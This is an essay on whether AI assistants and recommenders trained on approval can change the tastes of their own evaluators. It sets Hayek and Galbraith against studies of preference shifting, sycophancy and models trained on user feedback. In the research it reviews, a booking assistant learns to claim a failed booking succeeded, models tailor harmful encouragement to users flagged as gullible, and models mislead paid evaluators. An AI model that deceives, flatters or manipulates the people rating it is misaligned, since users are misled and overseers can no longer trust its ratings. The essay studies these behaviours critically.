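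Approval is still some evidence in a taste's favor, particularly when the influence behind it often fails. Many people leave school disliking poetry and readily say so. Since the lessons clearly do not make everyone like poetry, we have more reason to listen to the people who came out loving it. If every pupil praised whatever the teacher assigned, good or bad, their praise would be weak evidence that the poems were good.

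### Does it matter who profits?

Suppose the vaccine's manufacturer prints the health department's poster, with the same figures and photograph. Parents who see it think the same thoughts and come to want the same injection. If we judge an influence only by how the want arose, we must judge both posters the same way, so profit by itself cannot make an influence manipulative. An influence can also be manipulative without any profit. A commenter on Crisp's blog post *a world without advertising* (2012) asked whether it could be permissible to subvert people's autonomy to help those who need aid.

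Tibor Machan, in another essay in Vaidya's collection, defends the merchant's right to look after himself. He thinks sellers must be honest but need not volunteer everything that would help the buyer, such as a lower price down the road, just as job applicants do not list their rejected articles. He leaves it to buyers to be prudent. This is reasonable when the buyer knows what she wants and the seller only offers to supply it. It is less reassuring when the seller has changed what she wants, because even a prudent buyer will then compare the goods by a standard the seller gave her.

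Profit matters more for predicting which wants somebody will try to create. Suppose a company can promote either a plain oat cereal, on which it makes 20 cents a box, or a sugary one, on which it makes 60, and the same campaign would sell a million boxes of either. It would earn $400,000 more from the sugary cereal, whichever is better for the people who eat it. A teacher's salary is the same whether her pupils come to like Keats or Kipling, so she can choose the poet she thinks will do them most good. She may choose badly, and officials in a health department may care more about reaching a target than about the children, but neither she nor they have a financial reason to prefer the worse option.

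The economist Philip Nelson, whose argument Arrington reports, thought that the profit motive helped the buyer. He argued that heavy advertising is a sign of a good product because it doesn't pay to advertise a bad one heavily, so even people who buy for silly reasons end up with the better purchase. Crisp answers that this works only if customers judge the product on its merits once they have it, which he thinks persuasive advertising prevents. Even if Crisp is wrong about that, a heavily advertised product need not be a good one, because most brands in the television study advertised at a loss.

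Even where Nelson is right, the company has reason to satisfy customers enough that they come back, and they will judge the cereal by whatever tastes they have after the campaign. It gains nothing by sparing them harm that they won't trace to the cereal, such as bad teeth ten years later. If the town paid Galbraith's doctor for every hospital bed he filled, the pedestrians' injuries would be no worse, but he would have a reason to keep hitting people with his car.

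## Can AI systems change the tastes of the people who judge them?

A cereal company pays separately for making its cereal and advertising it. The developer of an AI assistant may not need separate advertising to shape people's tastes, because the assistant's answers can also influence what they like. If the developer then uses people's ratings to improve the assistant, people whose tastes it has influenced help decide what counts as an improvement.

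An evaluator is a person whose ratings or choices developers use to train or score an AI system. Developers pay some evaluators to compare answers, while others are ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. Approval is an evaluator's favourable rating or choice.

Suppose an assistant drafts letters. Users mark the drafts they like, the developer adjusts the system to make similar drafts more likely, and the process repeats. Meanwhile, reading the drafts may change the tastes by which users judge the next batch. Suppose each version is a little more ornate than the last, and 52% of users prefer it because they have grown used to the one before. After ten rounds, each of which looked like a small improvement, users may approve of letters that most of them would have laughed at in the beginning.

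This can happen even if nobody at the company wants ornate letters. Hayek might add that it isn't sinister, since English novelists and their readers have been changing one another in much the same way for centuries. But the developer could not tell from the ratings alone whether the letters had improved or the users' tastes had changed.

### Four stars for a wedding speech

A man asks an AI assistant for a wedding speech and gives the speech four stars. He would have given three to a speech from the assistant's previous version. The new speech may be better, but if it isn't, the extra star could have several causes.

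A man might give four stars to a speech an AI assistant wrote for him for any of three reasons, and only the third is a change in taste. His verdict may have been swayed because the assistant called his ideas for the speech brilliant, which put him in a generous mood. By the next morning he would give it three. He may instead have a mistaken belief about the speech's quality because it contains a witty remark that the assistant made up and attributed to Mark Twain. He would give it three if he knew, but he won't find that out by sleeping on it. Finally, his taste may have changed because a year of the assistant's prose has given him a liking for florid speeches. He would still give it four stars the next morning, knowing every fact about it, and he now finds his brother's plain speeches dull.

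A taste change need not be bad, as the case of Hayek's pupils shows. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, and call for a new science to study all three. But their definition of a preference is too broad to be useful here. It includes any mental process, conscious or not, that produces a sense of liking or disliking, so the man's good mood would count as a preference and its passing as a preference change.

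The paper also cites a more helpful proof by Armstrong and Mindermann. An observer who sees only what a person does cannot work out both what she prefers and how rational she is without making assumptions about what counts as rational. Four stars from a man with good judgment and a taste for florid speeches look the same as four stars from a man who likes plain speeches and is easily flattered.

People's choices can be a poor guide to what they value, even when nobody's tastes or beliefs have changed. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (2025), Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck give every film or programme a lasting value and an immediate appeal, and assume that people pay more attention to value when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose a documentary has a value of 8 and an appeal of 2, and a celebrity quiz has a value of 3 and an appeal of 9. A viewer who gives value a weight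 of 0.3 and appeal a weight of 0.7 when choosing will watch the quiz, which scores 7.2 to the documentary's 3.8. If she changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 when rating, the documentary scores 6.8 and the quiz 4.2. A system would therefore offer her quizzes if it were adjusted to her choices and documentaries if it were adjusted to her ratings.

### Simulated viewers whose tastes can bend

Recommender systems, which pick the films, posts or books a person sees, raised these questions before chatbots did. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) asked what a recommender would do if it could make its users easier to please.

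The users were simulated, and each one's taste was represented as a direction on a circle. Nearly all began near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender offered a selection and the user picked something. Her taste then moved a little towards the one that would make her most satisfied with what she expected to see next. She was rather like Elster's fox, who comes to dislike the grapes he can't reach, except that she came to like what was on offer. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle also chose less randomly, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' tastes there.

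Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender that maximised engagement at each step with one that maximised it over the whole sequence. They scored what users consumed against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random selections.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes after random selections |
|---|---|---|---|
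| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender drove users away from their initial tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle. It scored best by the tastes it had helped produce and worst by the other two standards. A company that measured only engagement would have chosen it. The short-sighted recommender moved users the same way, but less.

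This is a clear case of taste change, but only because the simulation assumed that tastes can be changed. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn to exploit users whose tastes can be changed, even if nobody tells it to change them. It does not show that real people's tastes change in this way. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that real settings may differ. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

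### How hard is it to stop reading thrillers?

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of this influence among real customers. He used about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which other researchers had devised for film recommendations.

Suppose a reader is unusually keen on thrillers one spring and unusually cold towards them two years later. Barrier-to-Exit adds up her ratings between those times, giving more weight to books that fit the category closely. The more middling thrillers she rates in that time, the higher the barrier. Rystrøm takes a high barrier to mean that she had to work harder to show the system that her tastes had changed.

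After Rystrøm adjusted for how many books people rated, the barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or 43% over the twenty years. This fits the idea that recommendations increasingly kept readers in the genres they already read, though he says he has found no "smoking gun". Readers may also have stayed with thrillers longer because Amazon sold more of them every year. Rystrøm had no comparison group who bought books without recommendations, and he could see only ratings, whereas Amazon's system probably relies more on what people browse and buy.

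The measure also covers only very active readers who left a category, just over 50,000 of some 15 million customers. If recommendations had turned someone into a lifelong reader of thrillers, she would not be in the results. The study tracks how slowly some people's tastes appeared to change, so we can't use it to determine whether the recommender gave anyone a taste.

### Advertisements that follow people around

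Advertisers change people's tastes on purpose, while a recommender might do so as a side effect. In *Consumer Sovereignty in the Digital Society* (2024), the historian Alexandre Chirat, who defended Galbraith against Hayek's reading of him, applies Galbraith's theory to online behavioural advertising. This kind of advertising uses records of what people do online to decide which advertisements each of them sees. Chirat argues that it strengthens both the dependence effect and the revised sequence, and that an economy of digital platforms is a mature form of Galbraith's new industrial state.

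There is good reason to agree with him, because Hayek relied on the fact that producers could not target their advertising well. A piano maker who advertised on television had to show the same advertisement to every family watching, including those with no room for a piano. An advertiser who knows that a couple have just moved to a bigger house, and that their daughter watches videos of pianists, can target them much better.

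But advertisers can also use this knowledge to find people who already want a piano. Suppose a company shows an advertisement to 1,000 people who have been searching for tents, and 50 of them buy one. If 45 would have bought the same tent anyway, the campaign caused five sales, and some of those buyers may only have switched brands. Good targeting can therefore make advertising look powerful while it creates few wants. Better targeting strengthens the dependence effect only if advertisers use it to change what people want.

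In an earlier version of the paper, Chirat (2022) notes that platforms, more than industrial corporations, now preside over the allocation of resources, an important difference from Galbraith's time. This affects which wants companies have a reason to create. Ford needed people to want Fords, but a platform that sells advertising space can earn money whether people want cars, tents or pianos, so long as they keep looking and keep buying. Its interests are closer to those of sellers as a whole, and Galbraith's claim about welfare depended on how sellers as a whole affect people's wants.

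### A booking that never happened

With language models, the evaluator's approval became a direct part of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model of the time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks. Language models played the users who gave the marks.

In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to rate the assistant lower if it admitted the error. Training soon produced an assistant that said the booking had gone through. The user approved of this answer because they mistakenly believed it, but a real traveller would have discovered the mistake at the airport.

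In another setting, users described a temptation such as theft or drug use and approved of answers that encouraged them to give in. The assistant learned to give such answers. The users already had the desire, so their approval is best seen as a swayed judgment rather than a new want. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond this way, and described those users to the assistant as gullible or dependent on it. The trained assistant encouraged those users to give in and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

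The booking assistant came closest to changing what users wanted. Besides lying, it learned to steer some users away from the trip, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. When Williams and colleagues used another model to screen harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying and steered users away instead. A traveller who decides he never much wanted to see New York, because the assistant couldn't get him there, is like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. However, the users were simulated, and one remark about the weather is more likely to change a plan than a taste.

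Williams and colleagues describe a study with real people, by Wen and co-authors, from the same year. It found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead paid evaluators into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. Here too, the evaluators were mistaken about the quality of the answers.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users complained that the new version fawned on them, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and that the changes had weakened the main signal limiting flattery.

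OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before launching it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account of the episode, says that some expert testers found the model slightly "off", but that the company went ahead because ordinary users reacted favourably. So people approved of the answers one at a time but disliked the assistant when they saw what it was doing overall. This suggests that the answers swayed people's judgments on a very large scale. The update was available too briefly to tell us much about any lasting effect on their tastes.

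In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is sensible if flattery sways people's ratings without changing their tastes, because its effect on a rating may wear off. It would not help if their tastes had changed. The man who has come to love florid speeches will be satisfied with them in the long term too, so the new measure would count his changed taste as a success. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the far-sighted recommender moved people's tastes the most.

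### An argument, and an assistant that takes your side

The best evidence about real users comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which first compared 11 leading models with people. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members vote on who is to blame in a quarrel. The voters had blamed the writer of every post, but the models said, on average, that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

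Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In the second, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a version set up to take the user's side or one set up not to. On a seven-point scale, those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher, trusted the assistant more, and were more inclined to use it again. The version of the paper published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and reports that even a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

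These people probably already liked to hear that they were right, as most of us do, so the assistant satisfied an existing want rather than giving them a taste for flattery. Their view of the quarrel did change, and for some of them the new view was presumably mistaken. A person who thinks she was right will also think well of an adviser who told her so, so we can't tell from her rating that the advice was poor. The ratings were also collected right after the conversation, so they can't show whether she still thought well of the advice a week later if the quarrel was unresolved.

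| Evidence | Who judged | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Simulated users | Taste change, in users built to have flexible tastes |
| Rystrøm | Very active Amazon customers | Slower exits from a category, cause unknown |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Swayed verdicts and mistaken beliefs |
| Wen and co-authors | Paid evaluators | Mistaken beliefs about quality |
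| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Probably swayed verdicts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Participants in experiments | Changed beliefs about a quarrel, and higher ratings for the adviser |

None of this shows an AI system giving a real person a lasting new taste. That probably happens sometimes, because people pick up tastes from nearly everything they read and hear, as Hayek insisted. But we can't infer how large or common the effect is from studies that measured something else. To find out, a researcher could randomly assign people to write with or without an assistant for six months. Both groups would judge unlabelled pieces by human writers and other AI systems before the six months, just after, and again some months later. If the assistant had given its users a taste for its style, they would come to favour that style more than the other group did, even in work the assistant had not produced.

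### Rival assistants that flatter alike

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a single producer could deliberately determine what people want. But he expected rival producers, the example set by other people, and people's freedom to choose among offers to prevent this.

The 11 models came from seven rival developers in the United States, China and France, but on average they took the user's side much more often than people did. If developers compete for the approval of the same users, and those users approve of flattery, every developer has a reason to supply it. In Hayek's market, by contrast, the piano maker and the boat builder wanted the family to want different things.

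A second opinion may still help if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants wrongly clears the user in 51% of quarrels. If their errors are independent, all three will wrongly clear him in only about 13%, so at least one will usually tell him he was at fault. If they all err about the same quarrels, asking three is no better than asking one. We can't tell from the average which case is closer to the truth. The average also measures only flattery, and the same assistants may differ a good deal in prose style or in the books they recommend.

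### Friends who use the same assistant

Hayek expected a person's fellows to correct a producer's influence, but they are less likely to correct an assistant's influence if they all use the same one. Suppose a woman has five close friends who each chose an assistant independently. If hers has 10% of all users, the chance that all five use it is almost zero. If it has 60%, the chance is about 8%, and if it has 90%, about 59%. Friends tend to copy each other, so the true chances would be higher. Even if all five used it, they would still have parents, colleagues and old books to learn from, so a large market share weakens Hayek's condition but doesn't remove it.

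An assistant can also take the place of other people. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations". In their own experiments, the flattering answers less often mentioned the other person in the quarrel or considered that person's point of view. Someone who is less willing to apologise may also lose a friend who would have disagreed with him.

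### An answer made for one person

A television advertisement is the same for everyone who watches it, but an assistant can give each user a different answer. The experiment with the 2% suggests how far this could go. Using paid evaluators offers some protection. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the evaluator who will mark its answer. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. But a user's conversation may reveal that she is lonely or proud of her poetry, and a model could adapt its tricks to her.

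Personalisation strengthens Hayek's remaining safeguard in one way. A million people who get the same style of prose from one assistant may drift towards the same taste without noticing. If the assistant follows each person's inclinations instead, their tastes will drift in different directions and they will still have something to teach each other. Users can also personalise an assistant so that it flatters them less. A student who asks for harsh criticism of her essays because she hopes to write better ones is using the assistant much as Callard's music student used her class.

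An AI system adjusted for approval could accidentally create the wants it satisfies. A defender of Hayek could rightly say that nobody is deliberately determining those wants, since the developer wants approval and doesn't care whether the user ends up preferring sonnets or limericks. Hayek's concession, read literally, therefore doesn't apply. Galbraith's circularity claim still could, because it doesn't depend on intention.

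### Free to leave, and who pays for the advice

Users can switch assistants, and the complaints about GPT-4o show that a developer may give way quickly when users object. Those users could see what was wrong, as a buyer can when a cleanser doesn't clean. Choice protects people less well against an influence they enjoy. The participants who got the flattering assistant were more inclined to come back, so given a choice between the two versions, many might have picked the one that gave them worse advice. And someone whose tastes an assistant has changed will judge its rivals by those tastes, and may find them all a little dull.

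Advertising inside an assistant would add a producer trying to create a particular want. People could learn to ignore a labelled advertisement beside the answer, much as they can one beside a newspaper article, but payment that affected the answer itself would be harder to guard against. The study of established brands found that television advertising sold very little, but those viewers had not asked for advice. Someone who asks an assistant which tent to buy is likely to act on the answer. If a tent maker had secretly paid for that answer, the buyer might still give it five stars, because the tent keeps the rain off and he never learns about a cheaper one.

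## What does approval prove when the system has shaped its judges?

A developer may treat users' approval of an assistant's answer as evidence of a quality that doesn't depend on approval, such as the correctness of a sum. Or the developer may think that approval is all there is to quality. On some views, a joke is funny if it makes people laugh and a poem is good if readers enjoy it, so the laughter or enjoyment isn't evidence of any further quality.

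Galbraith's circularity claim is that satisfying a want can't justify creating it. If an assistant has helped to create the approval it receives, this claim raises a different problem for each of the two views of approval.

### When approval is evidence

Suppose half of an assistant's answers to tax questions are right. A user approves 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so an answer he approves has a 73% chance of being right. After months of reading the assistant's confident, flattering prose, he approves 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. His approval rate has risen from 55% to 90%, but an answer he approves now has only a 53% chance of being right, compared with 50% for an answer picked at random.

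An assistant's influence can also make a judge more reliable. Suppose the assistant had taught him to look up the published rules, and he then approved 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If half the answers were right, his approval rate would fall to 50%, and an answer he approved would have a 90% chance of being right.

Approval can still be evidence when the system has shaped the person who gives it. Hayek said much the same about wants that people learn from others. Approval becomes worthless when the system's influence leads people to approve of good and bad answers alike. The developer can find out whether this has happened if somebody can check the answers without relying on users' approval, as an accountant could do here in an afternoon.

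### When approval is the definition

Suppose a comedian's regular audience laughs at nine in ten of his jokes, while strangers laugh at three in ten. If being funny just means making people laugh, the regulars can't be mistaken, and nobody could play the accountant's role.

The jokes really do amuse the regulars, just as the green buttons satisfied everyone who had passed the machine at the shop door. But the circularity claim still applies to whether it was worth turning strangers into regulars. The regulars' laughter can't show that it was, because any comedian who managed it could point to the same laughter.

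The definition must also specify whose laughter counts. If the comedian claims that his jokes have improved because he used to get three laughs in ten and now gets nine, he ignores that the audience has changed between the two counts. If he defines "funny" as funny to strangers, the regulars' laughter is again only evidence that his jokes are funny, and rather poor evidence.

Much of what people ask assistants to write has some qualities we can check against a record and others we can't. If a wedding speech gets the bride's name wrong, that is an error even if the groom enjoys the speech, but there is no such check for its charm.

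### Rhyme and irony

Suppose a reader judges poems by rhyme, with a weight of 0.8, and irony, with a weight of 0.2. An assistant writes her a poem with 6 points for rhyme and 4 for irony, which she scores at 5.6. The assistant then switches to ironic poems, with 3 points for rhyme and 9 for irony. After she has read many of them, her weights have changed to 0.2 for rhyme and 0.8 for irony.

| | Old poem (rhyme 6, irony 4) | New poem (rhyme 3, irony 9) |
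|---|---|---|
| Earlier tastes | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Later tastes | 4.4 | 7.8 |

The developer sees only that her score has risen from 5.6 to 7.8, a gain of 2.2. We can divide the gain into a part due to the poem and a part due to her taste:

(4.2 − 5.6) + (7.8 − 4.2) = −1.4 + 3.6 = 2.2.

The new poem is worse by 1.4 when judged by her earlier tastes, and the change in her taste then adds 3.6. On this account, the assistant wrote a worse poem and changed her taste enough that she would like it.

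But we could equally well change her taste first and the poem afterwards:

(4.4 − 5.6) + (7.8 − 4.4) = −1.2 + 3.4 = 2.2.

Now the new poem accounts for the whole gain, and the change in taste counts against it. Both sums are correct, because her new taste made ironic poems more enjoyable and rhyming ones less so, and its contribution depends on which poem we use to measure it. Dixit and Norman faced the same choice between earlier and later tastes with advertising, and we can't settle it by arithmetic.

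Suppose the two qualities are instead accuracy and flattery, and the assistant is answering questions about her health. The old answer has 6 points for accuracy and 4 for flattery, the new one has 3 and 9, and she has learned to care mostly about flattery. The assistant resembled Hayek's poetry teacher when the qualities were rhyme and irony, but now it resembles Galbraith's advertiser. Since every number in the table is the same in both cases, we can't tell from the scores alone which one we are dealing with.

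To tell the cases apart, we have to know something about the qualities themselves. A wrong answer about a drug dose will harm a reader even if she has stopped caring about accuracy, but she loses little when rhyme disappears if she no longer misses it. She may also have had good reasons to care about accuracy in the first place, and her later indifference doesn't show that those reasons were wrong.

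### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this problem a general form. Researchers usually describe an AI system's task with a set of situations, a set of actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a single reward function that scores every action. The system looks for the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected total score.

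Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible states of mind for the person, each with its own reward function. The system's actions can move her from one to another. A state of mind includes anything that affects the marks she gives, such as her beliefs and moods, so the model covers swayed verdicts and mistaken beliefs as well as changes in taste. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the marks she would give in every state of mind she could reach.

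In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he goes back to normal.

| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his normal state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the marks Bob gives at the time. Over two steps, it gets 20 by leaving him alone and 0 by showing him the theories (−100, then 100), so it does best to leave him alone. Over three steps, it gets 30 by leaving him alone and 100 by showing him the theories, so it does best to convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person's state of mind can change only once. If the system can get more per step, on average, after the change than it ever could before, then over a long enough period every best policy brings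 about the change.

Most people would say that the system has wronged Bob. But Carroll and colleagues also describe a mathematically identical case. Diana is tired and lying on the couch with her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates being nudged while she is tired, but approves of it once she has some energy. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her. A rule that uses only the marks therefore cannot both protect Bob from the theories and let the trainer nudge Diana.

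### Eight ways of adding up the marks

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give the system. The objectives differ mainly in which of the person's states of mind is used to evaluate the system.

| Objective | Whose marks count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | The system converts Bob if it has three steps |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It converts him even if it has only one |
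| Initial reward | The person's at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the system | It can still push people into lives they will hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how his state of mind develops | It may never nudge Diana |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next action only | It serves clickbait |
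| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that the designer thinks is right | The designer has to choose, and may choose badly |
| ParetoUD | Those of every state of mind, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Initial reward is the objective closest to judging by earlier tastes. It can still give the system a reason to influence people, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. An assistant that maximises his initial marks will push him into becoming one. He then finds that he dislikes the life, but the assistant goes on encouraging him because it counts only the marks of his earlier self, who wanted to be a poet. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, since without the assistant he would have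 kept his ambition.

Real-time reward has another weakness, which matters for anyone who relies on ratings. In one example, a person gives inaction 5 and influence 0 in one state of mind, and 25 and 20 in the other. Suppose, similarly, that an evaluator gives a plain answer 5 and a flattering one 0, but flattery improves her mood so much that she adds 20 to whatever comes next. Three plain answers earn 15 in total, while two flattering answers followed by a plain one earn 0, 20 and 25, a total of 45. A system that maximises her marks will therefore flatter her, even though she prefers the plain answer in either mood.

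Looking only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. Clickbait gets a click at once and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system is more likely to serve it than a far-sighted one. A system may also be less short-sighted than it looks. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing whichever it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the company keeps retraining it on the results, and its predictions are good enough, it will end up with the policy a far-sighted system would have found.

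They think ordinary training on human ratings is similar to maximising final reward, because an evaluator compares two answers after reading them, when the answers may already have changed her state of mind. The analogy is loose, and they admit that the same training looks like the myopic objective if a whole reply counts as one step.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is the most cautious of the eight. It first rules out any policy that the person would rate below doing nothing in some state of mind. From the rest, it picks a policy that no other beats in one state of mind without being rated lower in another. Carroll and colleagues compare this with a test that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed for nudges, which requires the person to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

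Under this rule, the ironic poem fails because it is worse than the old one by the reader's earlier tastes. A poem with 7 points for rhyme and 7 for irony passes, because it scores 7 under either set of weights and beats the old poem both times. A system trained on her final score would still choose the ironic poem, which scores 7.8 once her taste has changed. Training for approval can therefore miss a poem that she would have considered an improvement all along.

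But the rule would also stop the trainer from nudging Diana, because tired Diana objects. It would rule out most compulsory poetry lessons for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers will have to either build systems that are safe but do little or judge for themselves which influences are acceptable. They remain fairly hopeful, because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose tastes are changing.

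The examples are tiny, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change it. A real designer would know much less. That assumption of full knowledge makes the negative result more persuasive, since the difficulty remains even when nothing about the person is hidden.

### Wanting to like mushrooms

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, suggest asking people what they think of their own tastes. A man may enjoy a film but wish he didn't, as with a guilty pleasure. He may also want his tastes to change. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, to avoid missing out on dishes that contain them. People also care how their tastes change, and may welcome a taste they acquired by study but resent the same taste if somebody instilled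 it without their knowledge.

These wishes could provide information that the marks left out. If Diana wishes she were keener on exercise, and Bob has no wish to believe in conspiracies, a system that knew this could treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should tell users how a recommendation is likely to change their tastes and ask whether they mind. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The comparison makes the recommender's task look a little easier than it is. A film classifier only has to watch the film, whereas the recommender would have to predict that thirty ironic poems will make a particular reader care less about rhyme. A more practical suggestion is to show her the tastes the system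 has inferred. If it has inferred a love of 1970s musicals from several she watched with her mother, she can correct it.

They also admit that a system could first change people's wishes about their tastes, and then change the tastes with their full permission. They think such wishes are more stable than ordinary tastes, which would make this slower, but nobody knows how hard it would be. The woman whose upbringing taught her to disapprove of her own dislike of washing the dishes shows that such wishes can be shaped.

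Franklin and colleagues say that a weak wish about one's tastes should not automatically override a strong taste. For example, a man who loves football and vaguely wishes he cared for opera could reasonably complain if his television showed him only opera.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Carroll, Franklin and Ashton joined Tan Zhi-Xuan in a wider criticism of defining human values as preferences. They list changing preferences as one of several difficulties, along with antisocial preferences and the problem of combining many people's preferences.

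### Remedies that would also close the school

A developer who suspects that an assistant has shaped its evaluators has several possible remedies. A good one should detect the flattering health answers without ruling out what the poetry teacher does, even though she also changes her students.

| Remedy | What it says about the ironic poem | Would it condemn education? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by earlier tastes | Worse, 4.2 against 5.6 | Yes, if pupils start out preferring something else |
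| Use a panel never exposed to the system | Worse, if the panel is like the earlier reader | Often, if the panel's verdict is final |
| Compare exposed and unexposed judges | Each group prefers a different poem | No, it only measures the change |
| Use judges exposed to rival sources | Depends on what else they have read | Usually not |
| Withhold reward for taste change | Worth 4.2, not 7.8 | No, but it gives no reason to educate |

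Judging by earlier tastes is simple if the developer recorded them before the system had any effect, but it also preserves whatever was wrong with them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who believes in his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even though he might have questioned them on his own.

The essay *static vs dynamic alignment* takes the opposite side, arguing that it is better for an AI system to follow what a person wants now than what he wanted when developers trained it. This is sensible if he changed his own mind, but less helpful if the system changed it for him, because a system that follows his present wants may still be free to influence his future ones.

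A developer who consults a panel of people who have never used the assistant doesn't have to rely on old records, and the panel members' tastes can develop in the ordinary way. According to Ashton and Franklin, Tom Everitt and his co-authors showed that a recommender loses its incentive to manipulate users if it serves the tastes they would have had without it. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome the change in their tastes. A reader who is glad to have discovered irony would find it strange if the developer consulted only people who hadn't discovered it.

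An unexposed panel also protects against less than it seems to. Its members can't have acquired a taste from months of the assistant's prose, but flattery can sway newcomers too, and in the experiments on quarrels it did so in a single conversation. Anyone who gives irony a weight above 0.375 will prefer the ironic poem from the start, so a panel recruited from a university literature department might approve it even though the assistant hadn't shaped their taste. And if most people use assistants, those who have never used one may be unusual in other ways.

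Comparing exposed and unexposed judges is more informative, because having both groups score both poems fills all four cells of the table. Exposed readers score the new poem 3.4 points above the old one, and unexposed readers score it 1.4 points below, so exposure has shifted the gap by 4.8 points. If the assistant had only made its users more generous, they would have added the same amount to both scores and the gap wouldn't have changed. The developer can therefore distinguish a change of taste from greater generosity, provided that exposure was random and the top of the scale didn't limit the scores.

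The developer still has to decide what the unexposed group should read instead. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, with random recommendations, and with no platform at all. Each comparison could give a different answer. None would show whether the change was good, since a course on modern poetry might produce the same 4.8 points.

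Judges who know rival sources come closest to what Hayek relied on. They can already know poetry, so this remedy leaves room for education. But a developer has to combine their verdicts carefully. Suppose a panel has 12 readers, and the assistant has given 4 of them its taste for irony, while the other 8 still have the earlier weights. The new poem wins with an average score of 5.4 to the old poem's 5.2, although 8 of the 12 readers prefer the old one. A system that maximised the average could do well by greatly changing the tastes of a minority. A vote would have protected the majority here, but it wouldn't help if all the rival assistants had encouraged the same taste.

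In its simplest version, withholding reward for taste change is the same as scoring by the reader's earlier tastes. If the developer subtracts the 3.6 points that came from the reader's changed taste, the new poem is left with 4.2, which is its score by her earlier tastes. The system will go back to writing rhymes. It may still change people's tastes by accident, since withholding the reward only removes a reason to do it on purpose.

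A penalty for taste change, like the one in Carroll's earlier simulation, is harsher than withholding a reward for it. A school that applied such a penalty would dock a teacher's wages for every child who came to love Keats. If the school only withheld the reward, it would pay her the same whatever the children ended up liking. She would be free to teach them Keats, but she would need a reason other than their approval.

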